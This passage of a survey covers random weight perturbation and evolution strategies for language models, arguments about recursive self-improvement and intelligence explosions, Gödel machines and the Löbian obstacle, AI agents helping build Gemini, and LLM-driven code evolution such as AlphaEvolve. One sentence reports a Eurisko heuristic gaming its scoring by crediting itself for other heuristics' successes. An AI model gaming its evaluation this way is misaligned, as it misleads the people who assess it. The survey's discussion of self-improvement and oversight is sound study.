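| PPO | 35.3% | 83.1% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 32.6% | 83.2% | 64.6% |
| Evolution strategy | 55.6% | 85.8% | 61.9% |
| RandOpt, 50 votes | 58.4% | 87.1% | 68.7% |
| Evolution strategy, 50 votes | 61.9% | 87.9% | 67.7% |

The comparison favours RandOpt because it answered each question 50 times, while the methods in the three rows above it answered once. When the evolution strategy could also vote, it did about as well as RandOpt. To reduce the computation RandOpt needs for each question, Gan and Isola trained a single copy of the model on answers from the best 50 copies, and it scored 84.3% on GSM8K.

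They explain the results with a picture of the weights as terrain. Around a small model, better weights are as rare as needles in a haystack. Around a large pretrained one they form a "thicket", so dense that a random step often lands on an improvement. To measure this, they define the *solution density* at a margin m as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the model's score on a task and ε is random noise drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a model scores 60% and 30 of 1,000 perturbed copies score at least 65%, the density at a margin of five points is about 0.03.

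Density rose with model size at every reported margin. At a margin of zero, as the models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of perturbed models that matched or beat the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. A margin of zero is a weak standard, because perturbations that only reshuffled a few borderline answers would pass about half the time, so those figures mostly show that large models tolerate noise that ruins small ones. The rise at larger margins is better evidence for the thicket.

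Gan and Isola also argue that the perturbed models are specialists. They ranked 500 perturbations on seven tasks and found that, in larger models, a perturbation's rank on one task predicted its rank on another less well. Specialists would produce this pattern, but luck could too, because if the differences between perturbations were pure chance, their rankings on different tasks would be unrelated.

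Pretraining is essential for RandOpt. When Gan and Isola applied it to networks with no pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. It also failed on GPT-2, an early language model with about 0.1 billion weights, and the large gains on Countdown began at around 1.5 billion weights.

A much smaller experiment suggests that random changes help when the pretraining has been varied. Researchers trained a simple network to continue curves such as straight lines, sine waves and square waves, and then made 1,000 randomly perturbed versions of it. These versions drew many different continuations, some of which fitted a new line well. When the network had no pretraining, none of the perturbations produced a good continuation. A network pretrained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so there was little to improve.

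Gan and Isola then checked what the perturbations had changed, using the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and the 3-billion-weight model. A strict marker rejected any answer that was not in the required place. RandOpt scored 86.7%, and the gain had two sources:

- 19.0 points came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and
- 12.3 points came from questions that it had previously got wrong.

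The model also lost 0.7 points on questions it had answered correctly before. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under strict marking, well below the 79.8% in the table, presumably because the marking rules differed. About three fifths of the gain came from changes in layout. The remaining 12.3 points look more like better reasoning, although voting can correct wrong answers without improving any individual model.

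### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then tested whether those gains depend on the weights. They first perturbed only part of the network. On Countdown, OLMo 3 7B scored 66.6% by itself and 90.8% with RandOpt. Changing one component in the first of its many layers recovered at least 85% of that gain, whichever component they chose.

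Next, Dufour and colleagues left every weight unchanged. At each step, a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest setting, chooses the token with the highest score. They drew a random number for each token and added it to that token's score at every step and for every question. One set of these biases might make the model slightly more likely to write "therefore", another "so". As in RandOpt, they tested many such sets on practice questions, kept the best 50 and combined the resulting answers by vote. The table shows OLMo's results on MATH-500.

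| Method | Candidates tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | None | 63.3% |
| Original model, vote over 50 random answers | None | 77.7% |
| Perturbed weights, best 50 vote | 1,000 | 74.7% |
| Perturbed weights, best 50 vote | 5,000 | 80.7% |
| Biased output scores, best 50 vote | 1,000 | 81.3% |

This doesn't show that biasing the output is better, because the last two rows differ by only two of the test's 300 problems. When Dufour and colleagues used Gan and Isola's own code and gave both methods 5,000 candidates, biases scored 72.7% and weights 70.0%, a borderline difference. Of 28 combinations of model and task, 22 showed no significant difference, and each method won three of the other six. But equal performance is enough to damage the thicket explanation, because random biases only change which token the network writes next, and so which text it continues from,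 without turning it into a different expert.

Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to diversity, selection and voting. Voting alone can improve accuracy a great deal. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a problem 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up in more than 15% of attempts. One attempt will usually fail, but a vote over 50 attempts will nearly always succeed. The attempts only need to vary somewhat, and it matters little whether the variation comes from altered weights, biased scores or the ordinary randomness of sampling. If the most common answer is wrong, voting makes the result worse.

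The second row of the MATH-500 table gives the result of sampling and voting without selection. Gan and Isola had also tested this and found it weak, with 66.8% for OLMo on Countdown. Dufour and colleagues got 92.0% from 50 samples at moderate randomness, as good as RandOpt's 91.8% in the same setting. Selection therefore contributed little for a strong model on MATH-500.

Selection matters more when the model is weak and its most common answer is often wrong. On Countdown with a 1.5-billion-weight model, ordinary voting reached 24.9%, perturbed weights 33.2%, and biased scores 40.4%. Selecting perturbations or biases in advance works because they stay the same from one question to the next, whereas a random sample that happens to be right on a practice question doesn't help with the next one.

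Qwen2.5 3B's score on the chemistry test rose from 7.0% to 31.9% with either method, but always naming the most common type of reaction also scores 31.9%. Selection may therefore have rewarded this shortcut rather than an improvement in chemistry.

Much of the specialists' apparent skill was also luck. In one search with OLMo on Countdown, the best perturbation gained 11 points on the practice questions but only 2.4 on new ones. The 50 chosen models averaged 69.7% on new questions, compared with 69.4% for randomly chosen ones and 67.7% for the original model. The chosen perturbations were no more similar to each other than randomly chosen ones were, so there was no sign that they lay in one particularly good region.

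Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that none of this rules out useful structure near the pretrained weights. They tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured density up to 32 billion. The theoretical argument by Dufour and colleagues covers only small changes to the weights, which they show act mainly by shifting the output scores roughly in proportion to the change. This approximation predicts 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred token at σ = 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at σ = 0.005, where the approximation is poor, so their results may reflect changes inside the network that biased scores cannot reproduce.

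The criticism also applies less to evolution strategies, which take many steps and can improve a single model without voting. Some of those gains may come from better formatting or more consistent use of the model's knowledge, but Dufour and colleagues did not test that.

### Adapting an ability and creating one

The amount of information that selection supplies helps show whether it is adapting an existing ability or creating a new one. RandOpt's perturbations contain no information about the task, so it uses the practice questions only to choose which 50 of the 5,000 models to keep. There are about 10^120 ways to choose them, so the choice supplies about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, which is too little to teach arithmetic. The evolution strategy in Gan and Isola's comparison used about 5,000 scores. If each score was the number of correct answers out of 200, the scores contained at most 5 kilobytes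 in total.

So the arithmetic must have come from pretraining, in which gradient descent adjusted the weights to fit an enormous amount of text. Gan and Isola cite another experiment in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 numbers. They compare pretraining to the Baldwin effect because both lead to starting points from which a short search succeeds. They found that RandOpt's gains levelled off with more guesses and larger models, and they suggest that going much further may require a more structured search.

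Evolution strategies can create some ability without pretraining. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from random weights to predict text one character at a time. The model calculated only with 8-bit integers, which makes ordinary gradient descent awkward. With a population of 1,048,576, it reached 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better and uniform guessing gives 8. A Transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by gradient descent, reached 3.58.

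This is an achievement for a method that calculates no gradients, but the comparison favors it. Both models trained on the same small amount of text per step, but EGGROLL used about 180 times as many hours of chip time. The Transformer learned by a basic form of gradient descent, which developers of large models have mostly replaced with better ones. Both results are poor by current standards, since a good language model needs less than 1 bit per byte on ordinary English.

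Fine-tuning needed a much smaller population than training from scratch. Thirty perturbations per step were enough to adapt a model with eight billion weights. The far smaller model trained from scratch did much worse with a population of two, and beat the Transformer only with a very large population. The experiment doesn't show how the 180-fold difference in chip time would change for a larger model. Even if it stayed the same, matching one of today's largest training runs would take 180 times the chip time to approximate the gradient that ordinary training already calculates.

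## How would deliberate self-modification work, and what stands in its way?

Evolution strategies have to test every random change they consider. A system could skip most of those tests if it could work out in advance which changes to its own design would help. If it also became better at this, its progress might accelerate. Researchers disagree about how long the acceleration would last. A system that had to prove that each change would help before making it would also face problems in logic as well as engineering.

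### Good's argument and the advantage of foresight

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could do the same in turn. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

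Good's argument begins with a machine that already exceeds human ability, so it doesn't explain how a machine could reach general intelligence by modifying itself. To do that, the machine would have to improve itself while it was still worse than its engineers at most things. The argument also doesn't establish how fast the improvement would be, since each new design could take longer than the last.

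Yudkowsky argued that self-modification would be fast in a 2008 debate with Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He thought a designer with foresight would far outpace natural selection. Such a designer can make several coordinated changes at once, even if each would do harm alone. In the puzzle with paired bits, it would flip both bits of a trapped pair. It can also cross a valley in the fitness landscape by accepting a worse design for a while, because it expects a better one on the other side.

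Most importantly, deliberate self-modification can improve the process of improvement, because a program that designs programs could use each gain in ability to find the next. Brains became far more capable over hundreds of millions of years, but they never began choosing the mutations.

Crossing fitness valleys and coordinating changes are advantages only for a designer whose predictions are usually right. Kaznatcheev's results imply that on some fitness landscapes, no efficient method can find even a local optimum without special knowledge.

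### Engelbart's tools

Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to secretly use a set of tools to improve one another until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but Hanson thought that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

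Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse the public had seen. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought the tools fell short because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

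Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was "recursivity", his term for, roughly, how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of its own resources or structure. A computer mouse, for example, helps an engineer work but does not improve the brain she uses to design the next mouse.

That is a fair distinction, but a self-improving program would still have to find the thousands of small insights. It might run many copies of itself to find them, which would amount to a large community of builders. Its progress would then depend on whether the copies became more productive faster than the remaining insights became harder to find.

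### Diminishing returns

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent vastly more on research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks cleverer researchers could not escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

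A formula from Bostrom helps to show how much diminishing returns matter. He divides the effort that goes into improving an AI system, weighted by quality, by the effort needed for each unit of improvement:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Suppose that intelligence, I, starts at 1, optimisation power grows as I^p, and recalcitrance grows as I^q. The rate of improvement is then I^(p − q). One unit of time in the table is how long the first doubling of intelligence would take at the starting rate.

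| p − q | Type of growth | Intelligence at time 0.9 | Intelligence at time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 10 | Already infinite, at time 1 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.5 | 148 |
| 0 | Linear | 1.9 | 6 |
| −1 | Ever slower | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Thorstad's examples suggest that q is greater than zero, but an explosion could still happen if p is larger. For example, a discovery that makes AI systems both smarter and cheaper to run would raise the quality of the research and the number of copies doing it. Researchers have not reliably measured either exponent over the range an explosion would cover.

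The exponents also need not stay constant. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest does not speed up, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. In AI research, the part that does not speed up might be training runs or building chip factories. Thorstad points out that a famous 1960 model extended the hyperbolic growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed.

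He is less convincing when he argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. A linear gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in those odds, so whether progress counts as slow depends on whether it is measured in rating or in odds.

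Chalmers argued that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing, who was only somewhat more intelligent than an average person, could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not given strong enough evidence for such an unusual kind of growth, though he does not claim that it is impossible. That criticism seems right, although his own evidence doesn't establish that growth would stop soon after machines reached human level.

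### The Gödel machine

A program that changes itself because it expects to improve can be mistaken, and the mistake might damage its ability to notice the error. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that avoids this by changing itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that looks for improvements. It also has a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, its goal, and whatever its designers know about the environment. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own code.

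In the standard version, the goal is to maximise the expected total reward from the present time t until the end of the machine's life at time T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)].

Time spent searching for proofs counts against the machine, because it could have used that time to earn rewards. The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can add only axioms, valid deductions and observations of the machine's own state, so they cannot insert an invalid step.
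2. A small program can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's software, called *switchprog*.
3. The searcher looks for a proof of the *target theorem*, which says that u will be higher if the machine switches to this *switchprog* at a stated time t₁ than if it does not.
4. When it finds a proof, the machine checks that t₁ has not already passed. It waits until t₁ and hands control to *switchprog*, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

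The target theorem is demanding because switching to a rewrite must be worth more than continuing to search, which may lead to a better one. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. Rewrite A would earn 2 per step but delete the proof searcher, so switching to A would be worth 2,000. If the machine waits, it will find rewrite B after 100 steps, and B earns 3 per step. Waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800, so the machine cannot prove the target theorem for A. If A kept the searcher and the machine still found B after 100 steps, switching to A would be worth 200 + 2,700 = 2,900, and the machine could accept it.

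Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite *globally optimal*, meaning that switching now has a higher expected value than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative, given the machine's goal and axioms and assuming the axioms are consistent. The new software need not be the best possible. The proof can be simple because the machine only has to show which option is better, not by how much. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment the rewrite takes.

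Finding the proof could take an extremely long time. The initial searcher gives each small program a share of its time in proportion to a probability that falls as the program gets longer. With 32 possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions has a probability of 1/32^20, or 1/2^100. Reaching it could take about 10^30 times as long as running it, much like guessing the 100-bit string. Schmidhuber proves that the search is of the best possible order, but his proof ignores constant factors, including this one. So the Gödel machine begins with something close to blind search, and differs from evolution mainly in requiring a proof instead of a test before it accepts a change.

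### What a self-improving system cannot prove

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore some real improvements. Engineers constantly adopt changes that they cannot prove will help, and natural selection also works without proof, so Schmidhuber is too quick to dismiss this limit on the grounds that people cannot do much about an unprovable improvement either.

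A more practical obstacle is that a proof applies only to the world that the axioms describe. Schmidhuber allows the axioms to state probabilities, so they need not predict everything. But nobody has described the internet or a hospital formally enough to prove useful theorems about future rewards. Nor can anyone usually prove that a change to a large neural network will improve its answers to new questions. Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself at a realistic task.

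A system also cannot fully predict a more capable one. If a novice could predict a grandmaster's every move, she could play as well as the grandmaster. She can still predict that the grandmaster will beat her. Similarly, a system choosing a more capable successor cannot check each future decision, so it needs a general reason to trust how the successor will decide.

An obvious reason would be that the successor acts only on what it has proved. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described why this fails when both systems reason from the same axioms, T. To rely on the successor's proofs, the first system would like to prove, for every statement S,

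if T proves S, then S is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 says that T can prove this only for those statements S that it can prove anyway. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add the assumption that S is false, and call the enlarged system T+. It follows in T+ that T does not prove S.
3. If T does not prove S, then adding "S is false" to T creates no contradiction. So T+ proves that T+ is consistent.
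4. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. T+ must therefore be inconsistent, which means that T already proves S.

Now let S be "0 = 1". A system that could prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy would also prove that 0 = 1. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

The system can still trust a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. But that successor can trust only one with still weaker axioms, so a system that starts with ten levels of axioms to give up runs out after ten rewrites. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in simple settings, but left open how a system that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to approve a successor.

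The Löbian obstacle applies to general trust, so a system can still make a change whose benefit it can prove directly, such as replacing a subroutine with a faster version. A system can also avoid the obstacle by accepting changes on evidence short of proof, as engineers do when they install software after testing it, but it then loses the guarantee that made the Gödel machine attractive.

### What rewriting can and cannot add

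Even if it doesn't need proofs, a program using only its own resources cannot rewrite itself into something that solves problems no earlier version could solve with unlimited time, as Lu (2026) shows in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*. If a computer can carry out every step of the rewriting, including changes to the part that chooses the changes, then one fixed program can simulate the whole process and decide anything the final version can. Such rewriting therefore cannot produce a program that can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

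This limit has little bearing on practical progress, because it ignores time and memory. One of Lu's examples is a program that stores answers it worked out slowly, so that it can answer more and more questions quickly. Under the theory, the improvement from 10^30 tests to 450 on the 100-bit puzzle would also count as no gain. An evolutionary algorithm that runs on an ordinary computer is subject to the same limit, so the result favours neither route to general intelligence.

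A program also cannot gain missing information by rewriting itself. If a person secretly chooses 0 or 1, and everything the program can observe is the same in both cases, it cannot reliably identify the choice however it revises itself. It has to ask, or run a test whose result depends on the choice. Lu therefore counts teachers, documents and experiments as separate resources.

Tests supply information, but passing several of them can be weaker evidence than it seems. In another of Lu's examples, a program must learn a hidden rule about the last three binary digits of a number. The rule outputs 1 if exactly one of the last two digits is 1. A wrong rule outputs the first of the three digits.

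| Number | Last three binary digits | Hidden rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

The wrong rule passes the first three tests. The third is useless because, for rules of this type, the answer for 6 follows from the answers for 3 and 5. Someone who knows the type of rule can choose better tests, but Lu proves that no general procedure can take any two programs and always produce tests that will reveal a difference if there is one.

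Lu also ran a small experiment in which a program revised its own method of choosing questions. After the mix of inputs changed partway through, the revised program could on average guarantee the right answer for 50% of inputs while it was still learning, compared with 9% for a version that never revised itself. A simple, fixed method designed by hand did slightly better, at 53%, and examined only 768 samples per round, compared with 49,920 for the self-revising program.

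### Eurisko and the success-story algorithm

Programmers built self-modifying systems long before anyone had worked out these limits. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, which explored elementary mathematics using a few hundred hand-written rules of thumb, or heuristics. It rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers, then stopped producing interesting ones. Lenat thought the heuristics did not suit the new concepts, so he wrote a successor, Eurisko, that could also revise its heuristics. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could alter another.

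Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game where players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. It settled on large numbers of slow, heavily armed ships, and Lenat won the 1981 tournament with them. He won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat regularly weeded out Eurisko's worse ideas and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

Eurisko then stalled for much the same reason as Friedberg's program-writing machine. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that AM had worked because it altered very short programs in a language that suited mathematics, so a small change often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics took more code, and small changes to them usually produced nonsense. Lenat could restore progress by finding a better way to write heuristics down, but Eurisko could not reliably do that itself. Its scoring was also flawed, and one heuristic earned a high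 rating by adding its name to the list of creators of other successful heuristics.

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues developed the *success-story algorithm*, a more careful way to judge self-modifications. The system records each change so that it can undo it. From time to time, it calculates the average reward per unit of time since each change that is still in force. If these averages do not rise from each change to the next, the system undoes the most recent change and checks again.

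Suppose a system made one change at time 100 and another at time 200, and has earned 450 units of reward by time 300:

| Starting point | Time since then | Reward since then | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 300 | 450 | 1.50 |
| First change | 200 | 350 | 1.75 |
| Second change | 100 | 150 | 1.50 |

The system keeps the first change because reward came faster after it than over the system's whole life. It undoes the second because reward slowed after that change. The method works without prediction, even if the changes are random.

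A change also gets credit for whatever followed it. If a change made the system better at finding later improvements, those improvements raise that change's average. The algorithm can therefore select for the ability to improve as well as for performance, which a single immediate test cannot do. However, luck can make the algorithm misjudge a change. If the task happens to become harder just after a useful change, the system will undo the change.

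### AI systems that do AI research

The closest current case is AI systems that help build their successors. A model can write software, design experiments or evaluate results for the next model, which may then do these jobs better. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, a report on Google's work, points out that recursive self-improvement in this sense need not involve a model editing its own code or weights.

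*Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 interview Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement with the recent leap in the abilities of its Gemini models and said that people would continue to oversee the process. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) reports that in parts of the research, AI agents test hypotheses, train trial models and evaluate the results, and that they directly control some of Gemini's computing power. No automatic process yet produces the next Gemini. Unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the size of the improvement in the interview.

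The company's own report from a month earlier was more cautious. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and said that people remained involved even where parts of the work were becoming automated. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives more of the report's findings:

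- AI wrote over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code.
- The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.
- An internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before.

The index rose about 30% faster after April, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The assessment also relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff, and all these figures come from the company.

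AI can automate a large share of the work and still speed it up only slightly. If AI writes most of the code but researchers still wait for the same training runs, the runs become the bottleneck, as Thorstad's argument implies. The figures don't rule out a faster feedback loop later. According to the same Russian article, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the firm Gladstone AI that they expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. No published measurement yet confirms this forecast.

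None of these systems proves that a change will help before making it. The models use their knowledge to propose promising changes, and then agents or researchers train a trial model to test them. Google DeepMind is trying to replace some of those expensive trials with predictions. Playtech describes an experimental system called Dream-RSI, which builds simulators from the records of earlier searches and tests thousands of search strategies in them. This resembles Campbell's chess player, who rejects a bad move in her head. It works only as far as the simulator matches the real experiments.

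## When a language model proposes the changes, what does selection add?

A language model can replace the random mutations in an evolutionary algorithm. Given a program and its score, the model writes a changed version. An evaluator runs the new program, and the search keeps or discards it depending on the result. Such systems have improved on published mathematical results and, according to Google, on software its engineers had already tuned. It is harder to say how much of this improvement comes from selection and how much from the model's knowledge.

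### From random edits to informed ones

The operations are still called mutation and crossover. In *EvoMaestro* (2026), a *mutation* gives the model one parent program to edit, and a *crossover* gives it two or more to combine. Friedberg found that random edits to a program rarely help, but a model that has learned from human code can change several lines in ways that fit together.

Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues measured this advantage in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They planted bugs in a short working program and counted how often a single mutation repaired it. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as they added bugs, and reached zero at five. The success rate of a language model trained on programmers' past edits did not fall sharply until the fifth bug. The model can fix all the faulty lines together, which random mutation can do only by luck.

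In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied the method to open problems in mathematics. Its language model rewrote short functions, and the search kept several separate populations, called islands, so that one early success could not take over the whole search. It periodically deleted the worst islands and restarted them with programs from the others. FunSearch found record-sized cap sets, collections of points with no three in a line, but it needed many attempts. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) cites two million programs, at a cost of $800 to $1,400, for one related problem.

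Language models may also run out of new changes quickly, a weakness that random mutation lacks. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models mutate programs repeatedly without selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared, usually with only small details changed. A standard random mutation did not converge in a comparable way. The experiment used a small special-purpose programming language, so the figures may not carry over to Python.

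### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. FunSearch evolved single functions, and AlphaEvolve can change whole codebases. It works as follows:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator.
2. AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from a database and builds a prompt from them.
3. Two of Google's Gemini models write changes. The faster one supplies many ideas, and the stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
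4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. The highest-ranked correct programs go into the database and can become parents.

The database keeps more than just the top scorers. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it uses islands or MAP-Elites, a method that keeps good programs of different kinds, such as short and long ones.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports testing its system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method takes 7 multiplications for 2 × 2 matrices and, applied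 twice, 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method indirectly, by using 15 mutations to improve a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent.

These claims come from Google, but anyone can check an arrangement of spheres or a multiplication scheme. Open systems have reached similar results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published scores on 5 of 9 problems. The practical results are much harder for outsiders to check. The table lists some of them, including several from Google DeepMind's second post a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

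| Application | Result, according to Google | Year of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling work in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing power | 2025 |
| A matrix calculation used to train Gemini | 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% | 2025 |
| FlashAttention, a routine used in Transformers | Up to 32.5% faster | 2025 |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | 2026 |
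| A model that plans power flow in electricity grids | Finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | 2026 |
| Circuits for simulating molecules on a quantum computer | A tenth of the error of earlier designs | 2026 |
| Delivery routes for the company FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient | 2026 |

The company also says that AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool in the design of its AI chips. Google Cloud offered the system to selected customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to an updated announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Both of Google DeepMind's posts are promotional and give a success rate only for the mathematical problems.

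Judging by Google's figures, the saving in Gemini's training time was small because the calculation AlphaEvolve sped up had taken only about a twentieth of the total. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a small example of an AI system speeding up the training of its own successors.

People did much of the work behind these results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used the system spent many months finding constraints and scoring rules that steered it towards valid solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that AlphaEvolve's loop "mimics natural selection", though in natural selection nobody adjusted the fitness function when a lineage stopped improving.

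### Is the variation still blind?

A language model's proposals are not blind in the biologists' sense. Its training makes useful edits more likely than useless ones, and the score and error messages in the prompt can push its proposals further towards what the task needs.

The changes that language models propose are still far from reliable. In *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a model was repeatedly asked for seven different versions of a program that packs 26 circles into a square, with the aim of improving it. The first version was valid 14.5% of the time and beat the program it was based on 9.1% of the time. At least one of the seven was an improvement in 32.7% of requests.

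Models also can't reliably predict which of their proposals will succeed. Smith had agents predict a range for each program's score before testing it. The true score fell inside the range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, and most misses were too optimistic. The predictions did not improve with practice.

So the variation is informed, but changes still have to pass a test to be accepted. The proposals are blind only under Campbell's later, looser definition, and on Kronfeldner's scale they are partially coupled. A success rate of one in eleven is far higher than in AutoML-Zero's hardest searches, where about one candidate in 10^12 was good, although the tasks were too different for an exact comparison.

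### Choosing the parents

Such a search can select the best program at the end, and it can also favour high-scoring programs as parents along the way. Only the second is cumulative selection, which made most of the tests unnecessary in the 100-bit puzzle.

The Japanese company Sakana AI tested the choice of parents in an open system called ShinkaEvolve. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, gave each program a weight

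w = s × 1/(1 + N),

where s rises from 0 to 1 as the program's score rises relative to the median, and N is the number of offspring it has already had. Suppose the best program has s = 0.9 and nine offspring. Its weight is 0.09. A program with the median score has s = 0.5, so if it has no offspring its weight is 0.5, and the search is more than five times as likely to choose it. Good programs have an advantage, but the search doesn't keep returning to the same one.

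On the 26-circle problem, where the aim is to make the sum of the radii as large as possible, they compared three rules:

- *Weighted sampling*, the rule above, improved steadily and finished best.
- *Hill climbing*, which always picks the highest scorer as the parent, rose quickly and then stalled.
- *Random search*, which always goes back to the starting program, did worst.

Lange and colleagues plotted these results but did not state the margins. They write that the ranking holds across all their tasks, but they show curves only for circle packing. Rejecting near-copies of existing programs also helped a good deal, which fits the finding that language models tend to repeat themselves.

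The ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system) does not isolate the effect of selection. Unlike the other two rules, random search neither chose parents by score nor gave the model feedback from earlier attempts. A fairer comparison would give the model earlier programs chosen without regard to score.

ShinkaEvolve's full run beat AlphaEvolve's published circle packing after testing only 150 programs. If the search had used each score only to accept or reject a program, selection would have supplied at most 150 bits, about as much information as 19 characters of text. Scores and comments in the prompt added more, but nearly all of the winning program must have come from the model and its instructions. The default instructions suggested placing circles at the corners and edges and named an optimisation method, SLSQP, and the winning program used both.

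### Sampling without selecting parents

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) provides the missing comparison between code evolution and simpler methods. The first baseline, *independent sampling*, asks a model for many programs from scratch and picks the best at the end. The second, *sequential sampling*, asks for a batch of programs, then shows the model a random subset of those that ran without errors and asks for another batch. Later programs can build on earlier ones, but a program's score doesn't affect whether it is shown to the model.

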